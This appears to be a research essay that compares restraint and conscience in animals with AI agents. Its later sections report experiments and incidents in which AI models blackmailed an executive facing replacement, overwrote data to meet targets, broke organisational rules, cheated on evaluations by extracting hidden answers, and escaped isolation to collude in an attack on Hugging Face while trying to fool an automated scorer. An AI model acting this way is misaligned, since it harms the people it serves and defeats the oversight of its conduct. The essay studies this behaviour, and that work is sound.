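Male rattlesnakes wrestle over females without biting each other, although a bite could settle the matter. In "The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973), John Maynard Smith and George Price used computer simulations of several fighting strategies to show that this sort of "limited war" can benefit the individual that shows restraint. Many biologists had assumed that animals hold back because all-out fighting would harm the species. But if snakes that bit won more females and left more offspring, biting should spread even if the species suffered.

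Maynard Smith's later and simpler version is the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals compete for something worth V. A hawk attacks and fights until it wins or is badly hurt, and if badly hurt it loses C. A dove makes threats but retreats if its opponent attacks. If V is 2 and C is 6, two hawks with equal chances of winning can each expect (2 − 6)/2 = −2. Two doves also have equal chances, but neither gets hurt, so each can expect 1.

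| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −2 | 2 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction p of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is −2p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 4p, and a dove's is 1 − p. Hawks do better than doves only when hawks are rare. Both payoffs equal 2/3 when p is V/C, or 1/3, and selection pushes the population back to that mixture whenever it drifts away.

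If all the animals were doves, they would average 1 per contest, but that population wouldn't last because a single hawk in it would get 2 every time. A population of hawks wouldn't last either, since they lose 2 in each contest while a lone dove among them loses nothing. The stable mixture leaves every animal worse off than if all were doves, so it can't persist for the good of the species. Some writers think psychopathy may persist in a minority of people for a similar reason.

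Retaliation can protect restraint better. Suppose some animals behave like doves until an opponent attacks, then fight back like hawks. In a population made up entirely of these retaliators, each gets 1 and an invading hawk gets −2. But doves do just as well as retaliators in that population, so their numbers can drift upwards. Hawks can return once doves make up more than three-quarters of the population.

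This restraint disappears when the harm from losing a fight is less than the value of winning. If V is 2 and C is 1, a hawk averages 0.5 against another hawk, while a dove that retreats from a hawk gets nothing. The population then becomes all hawks, although each animal would average 1 if all were doves. Male elephant seals come close to this case. They fight bloodily because a few males father most of the pups on a beach, and a male that never fights may father none.

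A dove doesn't hold back for its opponent's sake, so it has no conscience. The dove may not be prudent either, since a snake can inherit a reluctance to bite without ever estimating the harm a fight would do. Selection has favoured the reluctance because, in the past, fighting reduced an animal's reproductive success on average.

### A virus that killed more slowly

A rabbit can't fight back against a virus the way a snake can against another snake, but a rabbit that dies of the virus soon stops spreading it. In 1950, Australian scientists released myxoma virus to control the European rabbits that had overrun the country. The virus came from South America, where it causes a mostly harmless skin growth in a native forest rabbit. It killed 99.8 percent of the European rabbits it infected, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues,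 2022).

Milder strains of myxoma virus soon replaced the original strain. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that within two years the dominant strains killed between 90 and 99 percent of infected rabbits. Most of the strains collected from 1951 to 1980 killed between 60 and 95 percent.

Much of the change came from the way mosquitoes spread the virus. They pick it up on their mouthparts when they probe an infected rabbit's skin, so a strain spreads further if the rabbit stays alive with plenty of virus in its skin. The original strain killed rabbits in about 10 to 12 days, while those infected with the typical later strains survived for about 17 to 28 days on average. The mildest strains also spread poorly, because the rabbits' immune systems cleared them. In an invented example, a strain that infects one new rabbit a day for 5 days infects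 5 in total, one that infects 0.8 a day for 15 days infects 12, and one that infects 0.3 a day for 10 days infects 3.

*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments in which fleas carried the virus between wild rabbits. The best sources of infection were rabbits that stayed ill for several weeks and then died, while those that recovered were relatively poor sources. The successful virus killed slowly, but it did not benefit from sparing the rabbit.

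The rabbits were evolving too. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers took rabbits from successive generations and infected them with the same strain in the laboratory. Over seven annual epidemics, the share that died fell from 90 to 26 percent. A virus mild enough to spread well in the earlier rabbits could now be too mild, because resistant rabbits could control it.

The later viruses were often deadlier. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) reports that most samples from the 1990s caused a lethal collapse of the immune system, similar to septic shock, in laboratory rabbits with no evolved resistance. Some killed faster than the original virus. When Kerr and colleagues tested five viruses from 2012 in susceptible rabbits, three killed every animal within 13 days. A fourth was nearly as lethal, but five of the six rabbits infected with the fifth were still alive when the researchers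 ended the trial on day 19. Modern viruses cause a different disease, so comparisons with the old fatality rates are rough. Wild rabbits with evolved resistance would also suffer less from these viruses.

The epidemiologists Robert May and Roy Anderson pointed out in 1983 that parasites and hosts can be expected to evolve towards peaceful coexistence only if a parasite's spread doesn't depend on how much harm it does. People have often cited the myxoma virus as evidence of such coexistence, but its spread clearly does depend on how much it harms rabbits, and the most successful level of harm has changed as the rabbits have changed.

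### Killing more than they can eat

Predators sometimes show no restraint. The zoologist Hans Kruuk collected cases of "surplus killing" in a 1972 paper. On one dark night in the Serengeti, spotted hyenas killed 82 Thomson's gazelles and badly injured 27 more, then ate only a small part of the meat. Foxes did much the same in a gull colony, on nights so dark that the birds stayed on the ground and did not try to escape.

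Kruuk argued that a full stomach stops a predator from searching for prey but not from killing prey within easy reach. Prey normally runs away, so a predator that isn't searching rarely gets the chance to kill. There was therefore little selection pressure for a separate inhibition against killing. Some surplus killing is less wasteful than it looks, because animals such as weasels store the extra food, but storage doesn't seem to explain most of the dead gazelles.

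The hyenas were as indifferent to the gazelles as any imagined machine would be, but most of the killing brought them nothing. They are therefore a better example of a drive that doesn't stop than of a ruthless, efficient maximizer. Hyenas also live in clans, recognise one another and look after their cubs, so we can infer little about how they treat other hyenas from their indifference to gazelles.

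### Darwin's conscience and the veneer

Darwin thought conscience grew out of the feelings that social animals have for their companions. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that any animal with strong social instincts, including parental affection, would develop a conscience once its intellect was nearly as powerful as a human's.

His mechanism depends on memory. A hungry or angry man may satisfy his desire at someone else's expense. Afterwards, the hunger or anger is gone and he can't easily recall how strong it was, but he still wants the company and good opinion of others. When he compares the remembered desire with this lasting one, he regrets what he did and resolves to act differently next time. Language strengthens the effect because other people can tell him what they expect, and habit makes it easier for him to comply.

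Darwin illustrated this with swallows, which sometimes migrate while their last chicks are still in the nest because the urge to migrate is briefly stronger than the urge to feed them. He imagined that a mother swallow with a more active mind would arrive in the south and be unable to stop picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger. He also allowed that some people might have no such regrets. He called a man "essentially a bad man" if he has no sympathy and his social instincts don't outweigh his bad desires even on reflection, and thought that only fear of punishment restrains such a man.

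On this account, evolution could give humans a feeling of obligation without determining what they feel obliged to do, so following their conscience might not lead them to do anything people now call moral. Darwin wrote that if humans grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

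Darwin also saw that it is hard to explain how such instincts spread. Tribes with many loyal and courageous members would defeat other tribes, but the bravest men in each tribe would be the most likely to die young. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave part of the answer. A gene for helping relatives can spread if rb > c, where c is how many fewer offspring the helper has, b is how many more the relative has, and r is how closely related they are. For full siblings, r is 1/2. If a woman has one fewer child because she helps her brother, and he has three more as a result, then rb is 1.5 and c is 1, so the gene can spread.

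In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), the primatologist Frans de Waal sided with Darwin and argued that human morality builds on emotions that other mammals share. He pointed to chimpanzees that put an arm around the loser of a fight. He rejected what he called "veneer theory", the view that morality is a thin cultural coating over a selfish nature. Someone who held that view might say that the woman is only serving her genes. De Waal attributed it to T. H. Huxley, because of the lecture about fighting the cosmic process, and to later biologists such as Michael Ghiselin, who wrote, "Scratch an 'altruist,' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed."

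Ghiselin confuses why a motive evolved with what the motive is. Hamilton's rule can explain why the woman loves her brother, but she thinks about him, not about genes. She would be a hypocrite only if her love were a show that served a hidden aim, and the rule doesn't imply that she has one.

Christine Korsgaard made a different objection to veneer theory in a commentary published in de Waal's book. The theory assumes that underneath morality, a creature pursues its own greatest advantage. Korsgaard argued that to do this, an animal would need some idea of its overall good and would have to weigh its present desires against it, which hardly any animal can do. If she is right, the calculating egoist is no more primitive than the moral person, and both need a kind of thinking that most animals lack.

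Philip Kitcher, another commentator in the book, thought de Waal had refuted an extreme view too easily. He argued that sympathy in apes isn't enough to explain where morality comes from, because a moral agent also has to judge between its sympathies and its other impulses. A chimpanzee may comfort a friend and later attack him, and as far as anyone knows, it doesn't judge that it has let him down.

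### Rats that open doors

The claim that other mammals help out of sympathy is hard to test, because the helper may get something else it wants. In the best-known experiment, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011, *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*) put a free rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was shut in a plastic tube with a door that only the free rat could open. In daily one-hour sessions, most of the free rats learned to open the door, typically after about a week.

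About 77 percent of free rats learned to open a tube that held a trapped cagemate, compared with 10 percent when the tube was empty. *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* reports that the rats kept freeing cagemates even when the two could not meet afterwards. When a second tube held chocolate, they opened both and usually left some chocolate for the other rat. National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail* reported that all the females opened the door for a companion, compared with three-quarters of the males. De Waal suggested in the same article that the behaviour relies on old neural circuits that give mammals an emotional stake in another's situation, and that these circuits began with mothers caring for their young.

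Critics proposed that the rats opened the door because they wanted company. The rats in the test without contact had already learned that opening the door led to contact, so they might have continued from habit. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies, by Silberberg and colleagues and by Silva and colleagues, that used rats without this experience. These rats did not keep opening the door when it released the trapped rat into a more distant chamber.

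The critics also doubt that the trapped rats were suffering. Rats burrow and may like tubes. In an experiment by Hachiga and colleagues, rats that had spent ten minutes locked in a tube learned to press a lever to get back in, and pressed it sooner in later sessions. Nugroho and colleagues locked rats in a tube for four sessions and left them free in a fifth. In that last session, the rats still spent more time in or near the tube than chance would predict. Another team used a much smaller cylinder, in which the trapped rats struggled and were clearly distressed. The free rats stayed away from the cylinder and didn't press the lever that would have released them.

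An animal that willingly returns to a tube may still have minded being locked in, just as children will climb back into a cupboard that frightened them when someone shut the door. The presence of a cagemate does seem to matter. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first trained rats to open the door. The rats then opened it more often and more quickly for a cagemate than for an empty tube. The result is consistent with either sympathy or a wish for company, but the avoidance of the truly distressed rats counts against a strong motive to relieve suffering. A rat that opens the door for company isn't acting for the other's sake, though it does care whether a particular companion is there.

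### Chimpanzees with nothing to lose

Chimpanzees are closer relatives of humans, and experimenters can test whether they will help another chimpanzee when they give up no food by doing so. Joan Silk and colleagues (2005) tested 18 captive chimpanzees from two groups. Each could choose an option that fed only itself or one that gave it the same food and also fed a familiar chimpanzee in the next enclosure. As a control, the researchers sometimes left that enclosure empty. The chimpanzees were no more likely to choose the second option when another chimpanzee was there to receive the food. Silk and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees were indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members.

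Victoria Horner and colleagues (2011) got the opposite result from seven female chimpanzees. Each picked tokens of two colours and handed them to an experimenter in exchange for food. One colour brought food for the chooser alone, and the other brought food for both her and a partner. The experimenters wrapped the food in paper so the chooser could hear when her partner got some. All seven favoured the colour that fed both. They chose it less often when the partner begged insistently or pressured them than when she waited or drew attention to herself more gently.

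The token task may have been easier to understand, and the noisy wrapping may have made the partner's reward more noticeable. But seven animals is a small sample, and when Federica Amici and colleagues (2014) later used tokens, they found no such generosity in chimpanzees or several other primates. Felix Warneken and colleagues (2007) had more success with a task in which the helper could see what another was trying to do. Chimpanzees released a chain so that a companion could get through a door to food. Perhaps chimpanzees respond more readily to visible effort than to an unequal distribution of food.

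Of these findings, Silk's negative result also comes closest to describing the amoral agent of the AI debate. Her chimpanzees took their own food and chose as if the neighbour were not there, but they showed no wish to deprive it. Yet chimpanzees also form friendships and comfort one another, so indifference in one test is not enough to judge an animal's whole character.

### A reward for being approved of

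Humans show much more restraint and conscience than any rat or chimpanzee. They follow rules made by strangers, punish people who break them, and feel ashamed of things nobody saw. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes traces all this to the brain's reward for other people's approval, which he calls "Approval Reward". He thinks it makes approval good in the same direct way that food is good to a hungry person.

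The reward is strongest when a person and someone she likes or admires are paying attention to each other and he seems pleased. If he seems displeased, the signal is negative. She can also trigger a weaker signal by imagining how she would look to him. Byrnes guesses that an ordinary person may do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. His example is someone whose friends like baggy jeans and who feels a little proud whenever he puts on his own pair.

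This would explain why people follow norms in private. A woman who is certain that nobody will find out may still feel bad about breaking a promise, just as someone may feel anxious sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. In both cases, believing there is no danger doesn't immediately stop the feeling. Byrnes claims this only for the short term, and says the effect may be small. He also lists ways people can escape the feeling, such as not thinking about the person they have hurt, or coming to see that person as unimportant or as an enemy. Accounts of how ordinary people take part in atrocities describe similar ways of thinking.

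Approval Reward might also explain patience. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes considers a man saving up for a car. Byrnes thinks the man is probably already enjoying himself, because he feels proud of his plan and tells his friends about it, even though he appears to be putting up with something unpleasant now for a benefit in three months. The same reward would also produce less attractive behaviour, including flattery, bureaucrats who avoid blame, and teenagers who copy whatever slightly older teenagers do. It has no built-in preference for good norms, so a person whose heroes are ruthless could take pride in being ruthless.

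This reward for honesty needn't turn conscience back into prudence, because the reward is a signal that shapes what the honest person wants, and she needn't aim at it. Byrnes discusses someone who brings good news to a friend, Zoe. That person could be thinking that Zoe will like him more afterwards, or simply that she will be happy, and Byrnes thinks the second is nearer the truth. Similarly, a hungry man wants a sandwich and doesn't usually want it as a means to a signal in his brain.

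Evolution would have had a reason to build such a reward into creatures that plan badly. A perfect planner could get all the selfish benefits of being liked by acting decently whenever that served its interests. Real people, especially children, forget to do what would benefit them or can't be bothered. Byrnes compares this to the situation of people born unable to feel pain, who often injure themselves even though they know injuries are harmful. Wanting approval for its own sake, like feeling pain, can motivate people when knowing the consequences doesn't. On this view, conscience partly makes up for poor planning, which would explain why he doesn't expect a better planner to develop one.

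All this is a hypothesis. Byrnes places the mechanism in small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but as far as he knows, nobody has identified them. A commenter also objected that the account doesn't explain how people began punishing those who break norms, since nobody who had never seen it done would expect to win approval by doing it. Byrnes answered that people first get angry at anyone who makes their own lives worse, as when two sisters want different things for dinner. Observers learn that anger reveals what a person values, and people can then get angry at rule-breakers to show that they value the rule. The commenter found this plausible, though it depends on details that Byrnes hasn't worked out.

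Many psychologists hold that humans inherit mental machinery specialized for learning and enforcing rules. Cecilia Heyes disputes this in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* and proposes an account based on cultural evolution. Byrnes's idea falls between the two, because the reward he describes is innate but isn't specialized for rules, so people would have to learn them.

The most direct test would be to find the neurons Byrnes predicts. Byrnes expects one group to be active towards friends and another towards enemies, each inhibiting the other, like two groups of neurons that control hunger and fullness. If researchers found such cells in an animal and silenced them, its response to companions should change but its appetite should not. That would support the proposed circuit but not the whole theory, because an animal such as a mouse can't report feelings like pride.

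The theory predicts that people's private behaviour will follow the values of whomever they admire. One commenter on the 2025 essay reported something like this. He said that he had deliberately replaced the imagined person whose approval he sought with a fictional character, and began to feel proud of selfish acts. This is only an anecdote, but experimenters could test whether people cheat more in private after coming to admire a successful cheat. They would have to rule out the simpler explanation that the example taught participants that cheating works.

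Byrnes thinks that sympathy and the desire for approval come from the same circuit, so one might expect them to be weak or strong together. But another reader described having almost no guilt or concern for others while being extremely sensitive to their opinions. In an answer he called speculative, Byrnes suggested that the reader might feel guilt without noticing it, or might have learned to shut out sympathy because it was once so painful. Either could be true, but if hidden or suppressed feelings can explain every mismatch, researchers will need a way to measure those feelings independently to test the theory.

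### As natural as hunger

Whether or not Byrnes has found the right mechanism, conscience is an addition to the ability to plan. A creature can plan well without a conscience, and being able to plan doesn't give it one. Hunger is also an addition to planning. A planner that needed energy could work out when to refuel without feeling hungry, and a creature that felt hungry would still need to learn how to find food. If being an addition made conscience superficial, it would make hunger superficial too.

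For humans, conscience is natural in most of the ways that hunger is. It evolved, or at least the feelings behind it did. It appears in most children who grow up among other people, and someone who lacks it is missing something that human life depends on. Conscience needs teaching, but children also have to learn what counts as food, and tastes differ between countries. The clearest difference is that hunger, or something like it, is found throughout the animal kingdom, while the full capacity to feel bound by a norm is known only in humans. Humans acquired that capacity through a long history of living in groups, caring for slow-growing children and depending on one another's good opinion. A mind with a different history might have neither hunger nor conscience.

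## How far current AI systems pursue goals single-mindedly

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are LLMs that learn both from human examples and from reward, through reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing software. Companies run many of these models as agents, giving them tools and letting them work for hours without a person approving each step. Experiments and accidents with such agents give some evidence on whether they use forbidden means, hold one stable goal, and have anything like scruples. These are separate questions, since an agent can use forbidden means without having a stable goal, or hold a stable goal and still have scruples.

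### Two older results

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, so the researchers rewarded the program for points and assumed that it would learn to finish the race. Instead, it found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet it scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players. Because the program had no concept of people aboard the boats, its behavior is an example of a search exploiting a badly chosen objective rather than evidence about callousness.

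Pan and colleagues (2023) built MACHIAVELLI, a test in which agents could do recognisable wrongs. It consists of 134 text adventure games, in which an agent reads a scene, picks an action from a menu and earns reward for achieving goals. Labels on the scenes record whether an action deceives or injures anyone. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results: RL agents trained without ethical guardrails achieved the most goals and behaved worst. Language models such as GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between behaving ethically and achieving their goals. Pan and colleagues could reduce the harm by instructing a language model to act morally, but this usually lowered its reward.

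In these games, harmful plans were often among the most effective. But novelists and game writers like to let treachery succeed, at least for a while, and it may succeed less often in an ordinary office.

### Forbidden means

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment in which Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. The company's new plans also conflict with a goal the researchers had assigned it. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, the models almost never resorted to blackmail.

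The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways out, so we can't infer from these rates how often a model would blackmail a real employer. The models may also have suspected a test. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Other results in this field are harder to trust if models behave better when they suspect a test.

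Later experiments used more mundane temptations. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated jobs in which an honest agent would miss a performance target. In one job, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 who are eligible. Only 30 patients have a laboratory result at or below the limit of 10.0, and another 25 have a result of 10.5. The model Minimax-M2.7 decided without evidence that the 25 higher results might be typing errors and overwrote them with lower numbers.

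Grok 4.20 deliberately broke an ethical, legal or safety limit in 62.8 percent of its runs, and most of the 12 models did so in at least 25 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 never did so in its 80 runs, though Li and colleagues calculate that its true failure rate across scenarios like these could be almost 9 percent. Other AI models judged the runs, and no human checked their verdicts.

Each job came in two versions, one that told the agent it must reach the target and one that only described what reaching it would bring. Among the pairs in which a model misbehaved at all, it misbehaved under both versions in 109 pairs, only under the order in 50, and only under the softer wording in 30. So obedience to an explicit demand explains some of the misconduct, but much of it occurred without one.

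*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an agent keeps working after its user has left. The researchers built seven fictional organisations with staff directories, documents and work tools, and wrote 97 tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures and have only one, with nobody available to sign. The best an honest agent could do was stop and report. In half of the runs with a rule, the researchers pressed the agent to finish by telling it at the start not to leave the task undone and sending up to six automated reminders if it stopped.

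They also varied whether the user stated the rule or the agent had to read it in an internal document. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule, averaged across 12 models.

| Source of the rule | No added pressure | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. Under pressure, 98.3 percent of document-rule violations came after the agent had opened the relevant section. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule.

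An agent that cared only about finishing would have broken both kinds of rule equally often, because the rule, the task and the consequences were the same. An agent that cared about whatever the rule protected would also have treated them alike. The models mostly behaved like an employee who takes the boss's word seriously but treats the staff handbook as an obstacle. They differed widely, though. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke 1 percent of document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke almost 90 percent. Lee and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, and they applied the pressure through instructions, so models trained to be persistent might behave differently.

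METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, ran into the same problem while estimating a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

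If METR counts the cheating as failure, as it usually does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raises the figure to more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gives 71 hours with a very large margin of error. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, and it warns that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The cheating suggests that a limit on methods may do little to restrain this model when breaking it would produce the right answer. It is poor evidence of indifference to harm, because nobody suffers when a model cheats on a test.

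### One stable goal

A system that breaks rules might be pursuing one goal by every available means, or it might be muddled. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference by giving a model the same task many times and seeing whether its errors agree. They separate the expected error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error, measured as squared bias plus variance, that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its average is right, its variance is 9 and its error-incoherence is 1. If it alternates between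 10 and 14, its squared bias and variance are both 4, so its error-incoherence is one half.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Longer attempts were less consistent even on the same question, so the pattern was not just due to hard questions taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy.

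Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But the tasks they studied had clear right answers, and they believe training had rewarded roughly what its designers intended. They accept an important exception when trainers reward the wrong thing, because better models could then become very consistent at doing it, and *CoastRunners* is a small example of this.

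An agent with a consistent goal can also make inconsistent errors. A beginner at chess tries to win every game but loses in a different way each time, so her errors would be highly incoherent by this measure. The experiment shows that long attempts produce inconsistent results, which makes a flawless pursuer of a hidden goal less likely but doesn't rule out a clumsy one. Averaging several attempts also reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts, and an agent that can check and repeat its work may be able to do something similar.

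An accident in July 2026 provided more extensive evidence of what agents pursue. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI allowed two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the records, and they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

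The agents wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read the record of each run and reject any answer obtained improperly. They were wrong, because OpenAI had not set up such a check. Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had made the natural guess that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

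METR had an AI model classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 percent seemed mainly to want information about the scorer, while about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or the records of other agents' runs. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the model they used for analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models involved in the incident. Still, the finding is consistent with what the agents wrote to each other and with much of what they worked on.

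Up to this point, the agents resemble the scheduling program that finds a hidden pipe. For several days, they worked towards a passing score by methods no one had authorised. But an agent pursuing only its own passing score would not have done everything these agents did. Many shared discoveries that were of no use to their own tasks, and some took part in experiments likely to make them fail. One had a large budget left when others urged it to end its run early so that they might learn from it. It hesitated, then agreed, writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

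A reader of Cotra's essay described the agents more simply, as trying very hard to complete their tasks and treating everything else as a means to that end. This fits an agent that expected the joint research to help it later, but not one that set up an experiment knowing its run would end before any results came back. Training may have rewarded teamwork, or the agents may have been imitating how human colleagues behave, but the investigators did not study how the behaviour arose. Many agents also had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and took part hoping to find something interesting to share. The agents were far more persistent than a "hot mess" but less calculating than a paperclip maximizer.

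### Signs of scruple

Some agents in the same records hesitated. One noticed what the others were doing, called it malicious and stayed out. Another continued the attack but didn't shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines, citing the ethical risk. A third considered writing to a real researcher to request access to some data, and asked the group whether anyone objected. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating someone, and the third dropped it, although both were working in a system they had no right to use.

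METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Many knew that the attack was outside their assignment, and one justified continuing partly by saying that its peers were doing the same. In all the records, the investigators found three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did so.

Prudence doesn't explain the agents' behaviour very well either. They worked hard to deceive the scorer but seldom wrote about hiding from people, even though people were far more able to stop them. Training may explain this better than trust does, since automated scorers usually decide the reward during training.

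The agents were willing to help each other and ready to attack strangers, which may look like human loyalty to a group. If so, the group was unusual, because its members were copies of the same or similar models and had discovered each other a few hours or days earlier. When an agent writes that it is being altruistic, this is evidence about its motives but not proof, as with a person's diary.

Li and colleagues asked each model to judge its own runs as if they were someone else's. The 11 models that had misbehaved labelled 247 of their 298 offending runs (83 percent) unethical. A model can therefore produce the right moral judgement when asked and still not act on it while pursuing a target. It is less clear whether the models had made any such judgement during the runs, since a person may also see a fault only when asked to look for one.

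The models' behavior seems to depend heavily on context. In two of the simulated jobs, the agent had to check experimental data against a statistical threshold and write a report. When the report was for a scientific journal, the models falsified the results or otherwise misbehaved in 66.7 percent of runs. When it was for the renewal of a government grant, they did so in 4.5 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may associate the two settings with different risks and duties. If the models were firmly committed to either honest data or reaching the target, their behavior would not depend so much on who was going to read the report. It looks more like the work of a writer who has learned how characters usually behave in different situations.

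### What more reinforcement learning might do

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a similar description in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in late January 2026 (Kahn, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, 2026). Amodei objects to the assumption that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says his company's research has found that models are psychologically more complex. On his account, models inherit a wide range of human-like motives and characters, or "personas", from the text they learn to predict, and later training mostly selects among these instead of creating a new goal from nothing.

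This doesn't make Amodei confident that AI is safe. In his essay, he imagines models that take moral ideas to extremes, such as deciding to exterminate humanity because people eat animals. Others might conclude that they are in a video game and must defeat every other player. He says that such failures aren't exactly power-seeking. They could be just as deadly, but engineers looking for one hidden goal would miss them.

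The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Amodei's essay in his review, *On the Adolescence of Technology*. A commenter on the review rejected the accusation that Amodei had attacked a straw man. The accusation is partly fair if Amodei was objecting to the whole case for expecting AIs to seek power, because that case doesn't depend on an AI having a single goal. Extra energy is as useful to an agent that wants both paperclips and staples as to one that wants only paperclips. Amodei's objection is stronger against the claim that competence itself makes an agent ruthless. If a model's motives include real reluctance to hurt people, the number of goals it has matters less than whether that reluctance persists through training.

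Byrnes thinks the restraint of LLMs won't last, because he believes it comes from imitating people. As reinforcement learning supplies more of a model's ability, he would expect the model to use forbidden means more often and have fewer scruples, especially in skills that human text can't teach. On Amodei's view, the result would vary with the character that training brings out. He gives an example from Anthropic's research, in which Claude was told not to cheat but was trained on tasks where cheating was possible. After cheating, it seemed to conclude that it was a bad person and began misbehaving in other ways. When the researchers told it that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, the wider misbehavior stopped. If the reward alone had shaped Claude's character, changing the instructions should have made little difference.

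In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith responds to the argument that training gives AIs alien motives and that an alien superintelligence would therefore be fatal. He replies that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations it will actually face, including any in which it could do great harm. For example, an AI might have an odd idea of honesty that would lead to disaster if it rebuilt the world to contain as much honesty as possible, yet still tell engineers the truth whenever they ask about its work. On this view, more reinforcement learning is dangerous if it makes the AI stop following instructions safely in those situations.

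The July incident is a difficult case for this hope, because the agents had an unusual opportunity to do harm and most of them took it. But they were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting control over anyone, and OpenAI had not trained them to the standard that Carlsmith has in mind. One agent refused, which shows that a system of this kind can observe the limit, but a safeguard that works once among hundreds of agents gives very little protection.

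Li and colleagues compared nine models with earlier ones from the same product families and found that the rate of misconduct had risen in four families and fallen in five. OpenAI's rose from 6.3 to 21.2 percent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and Grok's rose from 40.0 to 62.8 percent. Most of the other changes were small enough to be due to chance. Nobody outside the companies knows how much reinforcement learning each model received, so these figures can't show how that training affects misconduct. OpenAI's own account of the July incident offers a more direct clue. As Lee and colleagues report it, agents trained to be persistent rarely gave up, and they turned increasingly to forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve. Byrnes would predict this behavior, but a persona trained to be relentless might also act this way.

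Researchers could test these explanations by giving copies of one language model different amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with forbidden shortcuts. They could vary the instructions, how much each shortcut would hurt someone, and the chance of detection. If Byrnes is right, the copies with the most training should take any shortcut that increases their reward and goes undetected, however much it hurts someone and whatever the instructions imply about the copies' character. If Amodei is right, the instructions should still make a large difference.

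Even then, good results would be hard to interpret. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, since training might have taught that model either to behave well or to avoid being caught.

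## Whether "psychopath" is the right word

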